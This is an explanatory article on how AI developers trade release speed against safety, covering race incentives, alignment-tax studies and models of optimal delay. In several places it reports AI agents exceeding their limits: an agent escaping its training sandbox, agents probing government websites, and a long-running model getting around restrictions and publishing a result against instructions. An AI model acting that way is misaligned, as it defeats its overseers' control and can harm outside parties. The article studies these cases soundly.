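# Safety-first and speed-first strategies among AI developers

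## What are safety-first and speed-first strategies?

Developers of advanced AI, meaning the companies and public projects that train their own models, differ in how much speed they will give up for safety. Advanced AI matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) and use superintelligence for systems far more capable than people. A developer with a safety-first strategy delays training or release until it has met defined safety conditions, even if this weakens its market position. A developer with a speed-first strategy advances and releases its models as fast as it can and handles safety problems as they appear.

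Safety-first and speed-first developers differ in how they handle a fairly ordinary decision. A developer is ready to train a stronger model. It has the data and the design, and it has paid for the compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that training uses). But its safety team wants six more weeks to finish testing, because it doesn't yet know whether the company's training methods produce real alignment, meaning a system that pursues what its developers or users intend, or only a system that behaves well while somebody is watching.

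*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, says the gap between leading American developers is rarely more than a few months. If Anthropic waited six weeks, it could lose its lead, along with some customers and recruits. Developers are therefore in a race, a contest in which arriving earlier than rivals brings a larger reward. The reward comes with the risk of a catastrophe, a failure or misuse of AI so severe that it harms everyone, including developers who did not cause it. A developer that starts now keeps most of the reward for being early but shares the harm with the rest of the world.

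No developer puts safety or speed entirely first. A developer that waited for proof of safety would never train anything, because no existing test can provide it. One that skipped testing would soon have nothing to sell, since people wouldn't pay much for a car without working brakes, as OpenAI pointed out in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). A developer can also be cautious about one thing and hasty about another, so it helps to consider each choice separately.

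### The choices inside a strategy

AI developers constantly have to decide how to divide compute and staff between safety and other work, and outsiders seldom see what they decide. A chip that is running safety tests isn't training the next model, and staff time is limited in the same way. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work in November 2026. Its other projects had to do without them.

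Developers decide when to start training a model as well as when to release it. Anthropic, for example, decided to put off the start of its next big training run from November to January. The start date matters because a model can do damage while it is still inside the company. In 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that acts on computers by itself over many steps, escaped the closed software environment that was supposed to contain it during training. A developer that is strict about release but trains without delay does nothing to prevent that kind of accident.

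Safety-first and speed-first strategies can be hard to tell apart when developers decide how to release a model. Holding a model back until it passes its tests is the obvious safety-first choice, but in *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), defends gradual release as a safety measure in its own right. He calls this iterative deployment and argues that it lets society learn to handle each level of capability and prepare for the next. His example is GPT-2, an early language model whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) OpenAI hesitated to publish because of a worry he now calls misplaced. The argument holds only if each mistake is small enough to learn from. It also applies poorly to downloadable weights, since nobody can recall them after release.

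Another question is what result would make the developer stop. OpenAI paused training in September 2026, for the second time in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which leaves the judgement to OpenAI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to a rule, under which developers would agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards suffice before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Without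 those details, it is hard to know what the rule would forbid.

### What the developers declare

OpenAI says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and it would set shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. In September, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had already backed pacing, which means advancing capabilities more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. He acknowledged that pacing has a downside but thought it was worth accepting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

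In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "middle way" between leaving the technology to others and building it recklessly fast. He also wants pacing, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects a pause, the extreme case of pacing, as infeasible and undesirable, and counts on competitors to copy careful practices in a "race to the top".

Google DeepMind has set out its position more in its leaders' remarks than in any single plan. Its co-founder Shane Legg told the Financial Times that capabilities must not run ahead of safety, and called Amodei's idea of slower releases worth considering. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of that report, also includes Google executive James Manyika's remark that the only race Google wants to join is the one to get the technology right. In July, DeepMind's chief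 executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an AI standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*).

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta committed to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. Elon Musk's xAI set numerical limits in a risk framework that August, including a lenient one that allowed deployment if the model lied in fewer than half the cases on a standard honesty test. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, announced that it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, without selling a product in the meantime. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, aims at AGI and publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, so it cannot recall a model after release. All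 four positions predate the incidents of summer 2026 and are weaker evidence of current policy than the recent essays from OpenAI and Anthropic.

No developer on this list declares a speed-first strategy. A company that wants to move fast can easily describe its pace as responsible, and has good reason to. The declared strategies are therefore useful mainly as promises to compare with what developers later do.

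### How the question arose

People who worried about safety founded several of the companies now in the race. Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. OpenAI's founders, who started the company in 2015, argued that many AIs would be safer than one. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021 as a more cautious alternative. Each new company gave the existing ones another competitor.

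In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the late stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of capabilities, because it believed advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. Altman's principles of April 2026 no longer contain the promise to step aside, as Euronews (2026) observed. He instead expects periods when developers and governments must solve serious safety problems together before OpenAI proceeds further.

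OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote the early analysis that still frames the debate, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They counted a system as responsibly developed if most people would find its risks tolerable and would accept the amount of evidence behind the risk estimates. In practice this means testing during development, delaying release until the evidence has been gathered, and being willing to abandon a project that fails. Doing so takes money and staff time, and the developer may lose the advantages of being first: patents, scarce talent and data, and customers who find it inconvenient to switch.

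Drug companies also bear the costs of safety work and gain from reaching the market early, but they generally don't push each other to lower safety standards. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability law and informed customers make a drug company pay for much of the harm it causes. All of these are weaker in AI. Buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, developers themselves struggle to measure its safety, and much of the harm would fall on people who didn't buy the product.

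Competition makes this worse. When one company cuts its safety work to go faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's declines, so the others cut too. They all end up roughly where they would have been if nobody had cut anything, except that their systems are more dangerous. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem: everyone would do better if all cooperated, yet each believes it is in its own interest to defect. Cooperation here means that each company keeps up an acceptable level of safety work while still competing on everything else.

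Whether companies can manage that depends on five conditions, according to the researchers. The companies must trust one another and gain a lot from shared caution. A company that stays careful while others cheat must not lose too much, and a company that cheats must not gain too much. Finally, they must all stand to lose if they all abandon caution. OpenAI's summary of the paper illustrates this last condition with American nuclear operators, who created and paid for their own safety inspectorate after the Three Mile Island accident. For AI, the researchers suggest more modest steps: correcting false beliefs about the risks, sharing safety research, opening development to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to high standards.

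They also acknowledged the limits of their argument. It assumes that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, but in many markets the latecomer does better because it can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They treated companies as pure profit-seekers while saying they didn't believe this. They also assumed that safety work adds less to speed than other spending does, which is a much weaker assumption than that it adds nothing.

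An open letter called for a pause in 2023. Amodei still thinks the call came too early, because models were too weak to show the failures researchers needed to study, so nobody could have used the extra time well. By July 2026, concern about the pace of AI development had spread widely among the people building the systems. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. Sutskever and Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had named chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, each added a comment to the statement.

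### Three claims

Three claims recur in these documents, usually without their premises. The claim that pace and prudence must be balanced needs something like this:

1. Advanced AI can bring large benefits, and delay postpones them.
2. A developer that builds advanced AI before it knows how to make it safe risks a catastrophe.
3. Learning how to make it safe takes time, and a developer can buy some of that time only by going slower.
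4. Therefore the best pace lies somewhere between the fastest possible and a standstill.

Amodei would add to the first premise that delay may also let authoritarian states reach advanced AI first. The third premise is the most open to doubt. OpenAI reported in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an earlier strategy statement, that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If that holds generally, going slower also slows the safety research that the delay is meant to allow. The conclusion also fails if nobody can make advanced AI safe in any reasonable time, because the right pace is then a standstill. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that it can be done but doesn't really argue for it.

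The claim that variety among developers reduces the risk of one approach dominating runs:

1. Nobody yet knows which way of building advanced AI is safe, or which organisation could be trusted to control it alone.
2. Developers that work differently tend to fail differently, and each limits the power that any other can gather.
3. Therefore several varied developers are less likely than a single one to leave everybody dependent on a mistaken method or an unchecked company.

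This is two arguments, one about methods and one about power, and either could be right without the other. OpenAI makes only the argument about power when it says that competition helps prevent power from becoming concentrated. The argument about methods requires that developers' errors be at least partly independent. Developers who hire from the same small pool and train their models in similar ways may suffer correlated failures, in which several of them fail from the same cause. Amodei's race to the top works by getting every developer to adopt the same safety techniques. That is good if the techniques are sound, but it removes some of the variety that would help if they aren't.

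The last claim is that competition, or a single careless developer, defeats both of the others:

1. In a race, a developer that slows down loses ground to those that don't.
2. Each developer therefore takes less care than it would if it could count on the others to match it.
3. A catastrophe harms everyone, whichever developer causes it.
4. Therefore one company's careful balance doesn't protect the world, and every additional developer is another chance that somebody is careless.

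The first two premises depend on the advantage of being first. If latecomers do just as well, developers are under less pressure to cut corners. The third premise doesn't depend on that advantage, because a developer can be careless out of overconfidence even without rivals. This is why many who accept the claim have little confidence in unilateral restraint, where one developer slows down while its rivals can still choose their own speed, and want a rule that binds every developer. It also puts the third claim in direct conflict with the second, since one more developer may bring a method that the others lack or may only add another chance of an accident.

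## Does making AI safer slow its developer down?

The argument for balancing speed against caution assumes that making AI safer slows its developer down, and formal models of AI races generally assume this too. If it were false, developers could put safety first without falling behind and would have no reason to skimp on it.

Safety work takes chips and staff from other projects. A finished model earns no money while it waits for test results, and never earns any if the developer withholds it. A model trained to be cautious may also refuse harmless requests. The benefits of safety work are harder to see because they are mostly accidents that didn't happen. An accident can take more time than the precaution would have. OpenAI, for example, lost training time in September 2026 after its agents probed US government websites. Customers also prefer a product that reliably does what they ask, and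 some alignment methods make models better at that.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with building it without that effort, the alignment tax or safety tax. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees two ways to deal with it. One is to get developers to accept it, through persuasion or an agreement among them. The other is to find methods that reduce it.

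In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, described three drawbacks of aligning a model. The performance tax is the ability the model loses compared with its unaligned version. The development tax is the money and labour spent on alignment. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a trained model fit for release. Leike suggested measuring the performance tax by the extra compute needed to make up for it. If the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, the tax is 100%.

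Leike's figures came from InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI made in 2022 by retraining its language model GPT-3 with human feedback. People compared the model's answers, and the training made the kind they preferred more likely. The first version did worse than GPT-3 on some question-answering and translation tests, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary training text back in. On average, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Leike guessed that the alignment work cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The work took about nine months, though OpenAI could soon do it in three.

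For most customers, then, the performance tax was negative. Human feedback mainly taught the model to do what its user wanted, and users will pay for that. Safety stops helping sales when the safe behaviour is something the user doesn't want, such as a refusal, or when it protects somebody else. Leike's example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. More people adopted the competitors, although the products differed in other ways too. He thought even a 10% performance tax might be too high in a market where customers can switch easily.

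The alignment tax matters less for an AI system that does alignment research, because such a system doesn't compete for customers. If this research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to 11%, which a developer could still afford.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The highest figures for the performance tax come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They tried two sets of examples, one in which a short, fixed thought led straight to a refusal and another, built by other researchers, that contained long chains of reasoning. After training, they measured the model's average accuracy on two mathematics tests and one graduate-level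 science test, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that it answered harmfully.

| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model almost harmless, but it reasoned worse than it had before any reasoning training. Training on the longer examples lowered accuracy by seven points and removed about half of the harmful answers. On another model, the longer examples lowered the science test score by eight points and slightly raised the rate of harmful answers, so a developer can lose capability without making its model safer.

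Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But their procedure was crude; training on short refusals took only ten minutes on eight chips. They also found that one model lost only one point of science accuracy when the safety examples came from a closely related model, and suspected that familiar examples reduce accuracy less.

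*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested that suspicion by rewriting existing safety examples to resemble the target model's own output. Training on the rewritten examples gave average reasoning accuracy 30.2% better than ordinary training on the original short refusals, with no loss of safety. The further the examples were from the model's own style, the more reasoning ability it lost. Much of the safety tax that Huang and colleagues measured therefore probably came from training on unfamiliar text, which a developer can avoid.

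Researchers still disagree about whether some tax is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) makes inevitability part of the definition and notes that a slight loss remained even with methods meant to prevent it. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes another such method, leaves the matter open. If J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) its performance afterwards, the tax is:

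max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

A model that reasons as well as before has paid nothing. This is the better definition, because it lets an experiment settle the question.

An OpenAI experiment improved a model's alignment with little or no loss of capability. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used the same amount of compute to train two versions of a model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training strengthens those that score well. For one version, they replaced 5% of the usual training data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. That version did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit, and significantly worse on three. It also scored 4.7 percentage points higher on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher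 on software engineering. Its gains in competition mathematics and instruction-following were too small to rule out chance.

Because the compute was equal, the comparison accounts for the ordinary training the safer model gave up. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the alignment gains disappeared, so the safer model's reward seems to have produced them. The safer model was slightly less useful, refusing 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, up from 1.5%. OpenAI was studying its own product and had an interest in a reassuring answer, but the experiment has a much better control than most studies in this literature.

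In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened earlier, while their models were still learning from general text. They added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the text. The share of test questions on which the model chose the misaligned action fell from 45% to 9%. After further training, average scores on seven capability tests were two to four points lower than without the documents. The model trained on the documents throughout lost eleven points on each of two reasoning tests, while models trained on them only near the end lost less on average. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Their models were also far smaller than commercial ones.

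Tests like these can miss some losses in ability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers checked for damage only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, and acknowledged that the methods might harm abilities they hadn't measured. More importantly for the choice between safety-first and speed-first strategies, all these experiments measure performance, not how long safety work takes. A developer may still need six weeks to find out that a model is safe, even if the safety training didn't lower any of its benchmark scores.

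### The frontier of safety and usefulness

These results are easier to compare on a graph of every policy open to a developer, with safety on one axis and usefulness on the other. Some policies are wasteful because another policy would increase safety or usefulness without reducing the other. The rest form the frontier, the best combinations that current methods allow. A developer inside the frontier can become safer without losing usefulness or speed, but once it reaches the frontier, it has to give up some of either to become safer still.

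The ordinary training in Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment was inside the frontier, at least on most of what they measured, since the same compute could produce more alignment and more capability. Better methods also move the frontier outwards. *Thomson* (2026) describes an attempt to change the values of open-weight models. The researchers plotted the remaining misalignment against how far the model's outputs had drifted from the original's, using drift as a sign of damaged capabilities. Their method reached any given level of alignment with less drift than a simpler one, and the advantage was greatest at the most ambitious targets.

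A better frontier doesn't guarantee a safer model, because the developer may keep its old level of safety and use the whole improvement to move faster. Its choice depends on why it cares about safety, which is the subject of *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Redwood thinks the graph describes some companies well and others badly.

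It works best for what Redwood calls a "rushed reasonable developer", a company that takes the risks as seriously as a safety researcher would but believes it would be disastrous if a competitor a year behind caught up. Such a company will adopt whatever measures give the most safety for the least delay. Even capability research could make it safer, because a developer with a comfortable lead has less need for extra speed and can devote more time to safety. Redwood expects this effect to be weak in practice, since advances leak to rivals through products, new hires, gossip and hacking.

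The graph can also apply to a company that cares less about safety, if people who do care have some bargaining power. Valuable employees might threaten to quit unless the company accepts safety measures up to a certain total cost. If the employees choose the measures, they will choose the ones that reduce risk most for that cost.

Often, though, the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. Employees may be angry about something they haven't thought through. An outside assessor needs arguments that its audience will accept, and a legislator needs rules that somebody can verify. A company under this pressure adopts whatever satisfies these people, so it may choose an expensive measure that looks good and ignore a cheap one that works. Redwood thinks such cases are plausibly more important than the simple compromises, and it recommends judging a proposal partly by how easily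 people can get a company to accept it.

If Redwood is right, many developers could probably become safer without slowing down. But a developer will make these improvements only if someone there knows about them and has a reason to push for them.

### What customers will pay for

Customers can supply some of that pressure. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, built a mathematical model of a developer that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. They might be travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers for it. A business's cost for each unit it sells is:

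a + b / Nᵝ

Here *a* is the cost when the model is perfectly trained, *N* is the amount of effective safety data, *b* sets how expensive the remaining errors are, and β sets how quickly more data reduces them. The developer and the business can both add to *N*, but the business's own data fits its needs better than the developer's does.

Each business adds safety data until a little more would cost as much as it saves. Tsoy found that competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so part of its gain comes from their losses. But the developer may spend too little, because its safety work helps every customer and the developer recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. The customers would be better off if they jointly paid for more safety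 work, but each negotiates separately.

In some markets, competition lowers the total, because it also cuts the businesses' profits and leaves them less reason to invest in anything. In the model, a legal minimum standard raises safety if it exceeds what the businesses would choose anyway, but a very strict one can make the market so unprofitable that the developer leaves it.

Tsoy's result gives some support to the view that safety sells, for errors that customers notice and are harmed by. The result doesn't extend to a race for advanced AI, because the main model has only one developer and so no competition to be first. The model also assumes that extra safety data never makes the AI less useful. And it leaves out catastrophic risks, which would mostly harm people who aren't customers and have no fee to negotiate.

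### Learning from early release

None of this removes the delay before release. OpenAI argues for iterative deployment partly because waiting can also be bad for safety, since a developer learns things from deployment that no laboratory test would reveal. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two ways that AGI might arrive. If it comes as a sudden jump, developers can only practise by treating weaker systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. If it comes through a series of steadily more useful systems, developers learn from each one how to make the next one safe, so holding a model back also delays that learning.

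OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers evidence for this. Employees had been using a new model that could work by itself for very long periods, and it got around restrictions in ways the company's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. When it recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

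This is strong evidence that testing before deployment isn't enough, but much weaker evidence for releasing models to the public early. OpenAI learned all of it from limited, monitored use inside the company, which a safety-first developer could also do while delaying the release.

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation and later headed policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's general argument. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought it biased OpenAI towards releasing a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. But if developers expect to find such evidence by deploying the model, they will seldom have it beforehand.

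The argument for early release works when the developer can notice a failure and withdraw the model, and the harm done in the meantime is bearable. A chatbot that gives bad travel advice meets these conditions. A model that teaches somebody to make a biological weapon doesn't, because that person keeps the knowledge after the model is withdrawn. A model that copies itself to computers outside the company's control doesn't meet them either. If a model hides its aims until it has more power, its developer may release many versions without learning anything about those aims.

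Even minor failures can be hard to undo. In one of OpenAI's cases, the long-running model published a result outside the company against its instructions. Staff quickly took the result down, but other people had already seen and used it. Nobody was hurt, because the result was a faster way to train a small language model.

Lessons from one model may also not apply to the next. Leike, writing about how quickly OpenAI had learned to align GPT-3, warned that the same techniques would eventually stop working on more capable models, and that people would need new ones for tasks too hard for them to judge without help. The case for early release is therefore weaker for the first model that can do something dangerous and new than for models much like the ones people already use.

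### How hurry affects quality

A developer that hurries may also do worse work, but this is hard to measure from outside an AI company. It is easier to measure in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the first team to publish gets most of the credit. Researchers deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each one on objective measures of quality.

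Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 of these structures. They used what scientists knew about each protein in advance to predict how often other researchers would cite its structure, then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other on the high-ranked proteins. Scientists finished those structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

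Hill and Stein allowed for proteins' size and complexity, in case promising ones were harder to solve, and the quality gap shrank by only about a tenth. The gap also persisted among projects by the same lead scientist, so it wasn't just a result of careless scientists choosing promising proteins. The link between a protein's promise and poor quality was weaker among publicly funded groups whose job was to map many proteins and who cared less about being first. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that asked scientists in several fields to imagine a randomly assigned level of competition. Those who imagined more competition expected to work faster and make fewer quality checks.

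The publicly funded groups also finished, on average, more than a year sooner than the ordinary laboratories. They usually didn't write a paper, and their proteins tended to be simpler, so the comparison of speed isn't a fair one. Fear of coming second damaged quality, but the comparison does suggest that spending less time on a project doesn't necessarily mean taking less care over it.

Scientists' fear of losing races to publish first was partly mistaken. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that the losers were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work at all, though they lost some attention and prestige. iSchools, an association of university information schools, reports that the 877 structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed overestimated both how likely they were to lose and how much losing would hurt them. AI developers who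 make the same mistake would be giving up safety for a smaller benefit than they expect.

Later teams eventually repaired most of the poor structures, usually by running a whole new experiment for around 120,000 dollars. Hill and Stein put the total cost at between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971. Slowing down the first team would have been cheaper. Biologists could pay to do the work again, but an AI developer can do that only when a failure allows a second try.

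## How fast should AI advance if safety takes time?

When a failure would allow no second try, a developer has good reason to wait until it knows more. But waiting has drawbacks even for a developer without rivals. In the meantime, people die of diseases that advanced AI might cure, and the AI systems already in use remain as dangerous as they were. If one decision-maker could set the pace for the whole world, the best pace would depend on how much harm each extra month of waiting does and how much it improves safety. Rivalry may keep real developers from choosing that pace.

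### The danger of a step and the danger of a month

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two sources of danger. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capabilities advance and is the same whether the advance takes one year or three. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up every month the model is in use.

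Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it leaves step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard. Suppose the models in use carry a hazard of 1% a month, which is the chance of a catastrophe that month if none has happened yet. Over 18 months the hazards add up to 0.18, so the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.18), or 16.5%. Over 30 months it is 25.9%. The extra year adds about nine percentage points of risk and brings no benefit unless somebody uses it to make the models safer.

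What a developer does during a pause therefore matters as much as how long it lasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists one kind of pause in which a developer uses all its compute to serve customers. In Gan's model, such a pause removes step hazard while it lasts but produces no safety knowledge. When the developer resumes, it faces the same dangerous steps and has spent longer exposed to the state hazard. If it instead uses the freed compute for safety research, the knowledge lowers the hazard of every later model.

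Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgements to quantify the tradeoff between speed and safety. By those judgements, AI advancing at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of it along the way. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the risk of losing control near 1% a month and to delay progress by no more than a year.

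Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times that limit. Devoting all compute to safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months, so reaching the limit would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could fulfill both promises.

One policy that can keep them is to put all compute into safety first and then develop AI along the original path. Compute quadruples each year in the scenario, so a developer that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which the policy works, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

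These figures describe a scenario, and its most important number, how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe, is a guess. Nobody has measured it, as Gan acknowledges. Experiments on alignment training measure how often a model misbehaves on a test, which is only loosely related to whether people will lose control of its successors.

### A worked example

A simpler model shows how the costs of waiting and the productivity of safety research determine the best delay. Suppose that a decision-maker will launch advanced AI once. After t years of delay, the chance that the launch causes a catastrophe is P₀·e^(−kt), where P₀ is the risk of launching today and k sets how fast safety work reduces it. The value of a successful launch shrinks at a rate d each year. Some people who would have benefited die, some other disaster may happen first, and the decision-maker may simply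 care less about later benefits. If a certain success today is worth 1, a launch after t years is worth, on average:

e^(−dt) × (1 − P₀·e^(−kt))

Call the current risk P. Waiting slightly longer raises the chance of success at the rate kP and loses value at the rate d(1 − P), because only a success has any value to lose. At the best moment to launch, the two are equal:

kP = d(1 − P), so P = d / (k + d)

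The decision-maker should wait while the risk is above this level and launch when it gets there. The starting risk affects how long that takes, but not the level itself. For a starting risk of 20%, the results are:

| k | d | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best delay | Value of launching then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 3.8% | 3.3 years | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 16.7% | 0.4 years | 0.80 |
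| 0.05 | 0.02 | 28.6% | none | 0.80 |

When k is 0.5 and d is 0.02, a delay of 3.3 years is considerably better than launching at once, which is worth 0.80. If d is 0.1 and k is still 0.5, the best delay is under five months and hardly better than none. If k is 0.05 and d is 0.02, safety work lowers the risk by only about 5% a year. The first year of waiting would then add one percentage point to the chance of success but reduce the value by about 1.6 points, so launching at once is best.

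Faster safety research doesn't always justify a longer wait. With a starting risk of 20% and d at 0.02, delay is worthwhile only if k is above 0.08. The best delay is longest, at about four years, when k is around 0.23, and it falls to nine months if k is 5. People could therefore reasonably oppose a long delay either because they think safety research is hopeless or because they think it's nearly finished.

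The example assumes that the decision-maker knows k, that k stays the same during the delay, and that enough work could bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero. It also gives no value to a world without advanced AI, which rules out never launching as the best choice.

### Bostrom's surgery comparison

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom values that world in years of life. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during surgery but otherwise gains many healthy years, while going without it carries a small daily risk of death that adds up. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette because about 170,000 people already die every day, so holding off on superintelligence doesn't keep people safe. He counts only the interests of people who now exist, which philosophers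 call a person-affecting view.

His first model is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they would have about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

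That is true for any x below 97%. The limit is so high almost entirely because the assumed gain in years of life is so large. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. For a starting risk of 50%, his formula gives these results:

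| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Here too the longest delay comes from research of middling speed. Later versions of the model add considerations one at a time. When risk falls by 10% a year, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the best delay from 9.4 years to 11.3, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that success would bring. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best delay drops to 6.7 years. Even if that life is infinitely good, the best delay is still 3.6 years, because the decision-maker wants to maximise the chance of getting it. At that limit, Bostrom's rule has the same form as d/(k + d), with d as the death rate plus the discount rate.

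Most people wouldn't accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying now. When Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth less than the last, the best delays get longer, though not dramatically.

A more important change is to let the speed of safety research vary. Bostrom assumes moderate progress until AGI exists, then a burst lasting weeks or months, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. Progress stays fast for about another year, slows for several years and then almost stops. Under these assumptions, the best policy is often to pause for some months or a few years after AGI exists but before wide deployment. If the decision-maker can also choose how soon AGI arrives, the best choice is often to speed up its arrival so that the productive period starts earlier.

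How long to pause also depends on how dangerous the wait is. If systems just short of AGI spread biological weapons or cause a war, the pause should be shorter. If medicine were about to cut age-related decline by 90% without AGI, most people alive could reasonably wait much longer, perhaps 50 years.

In his last model, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is. The starting risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test each time they cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the current risk, so a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone usually passes. Even tests this weak are better than a launch date fixed in advance, because the decision-maker can launch early after repeated passes and hold back after failures. The tests are useless if the people in charge won't act on the results.

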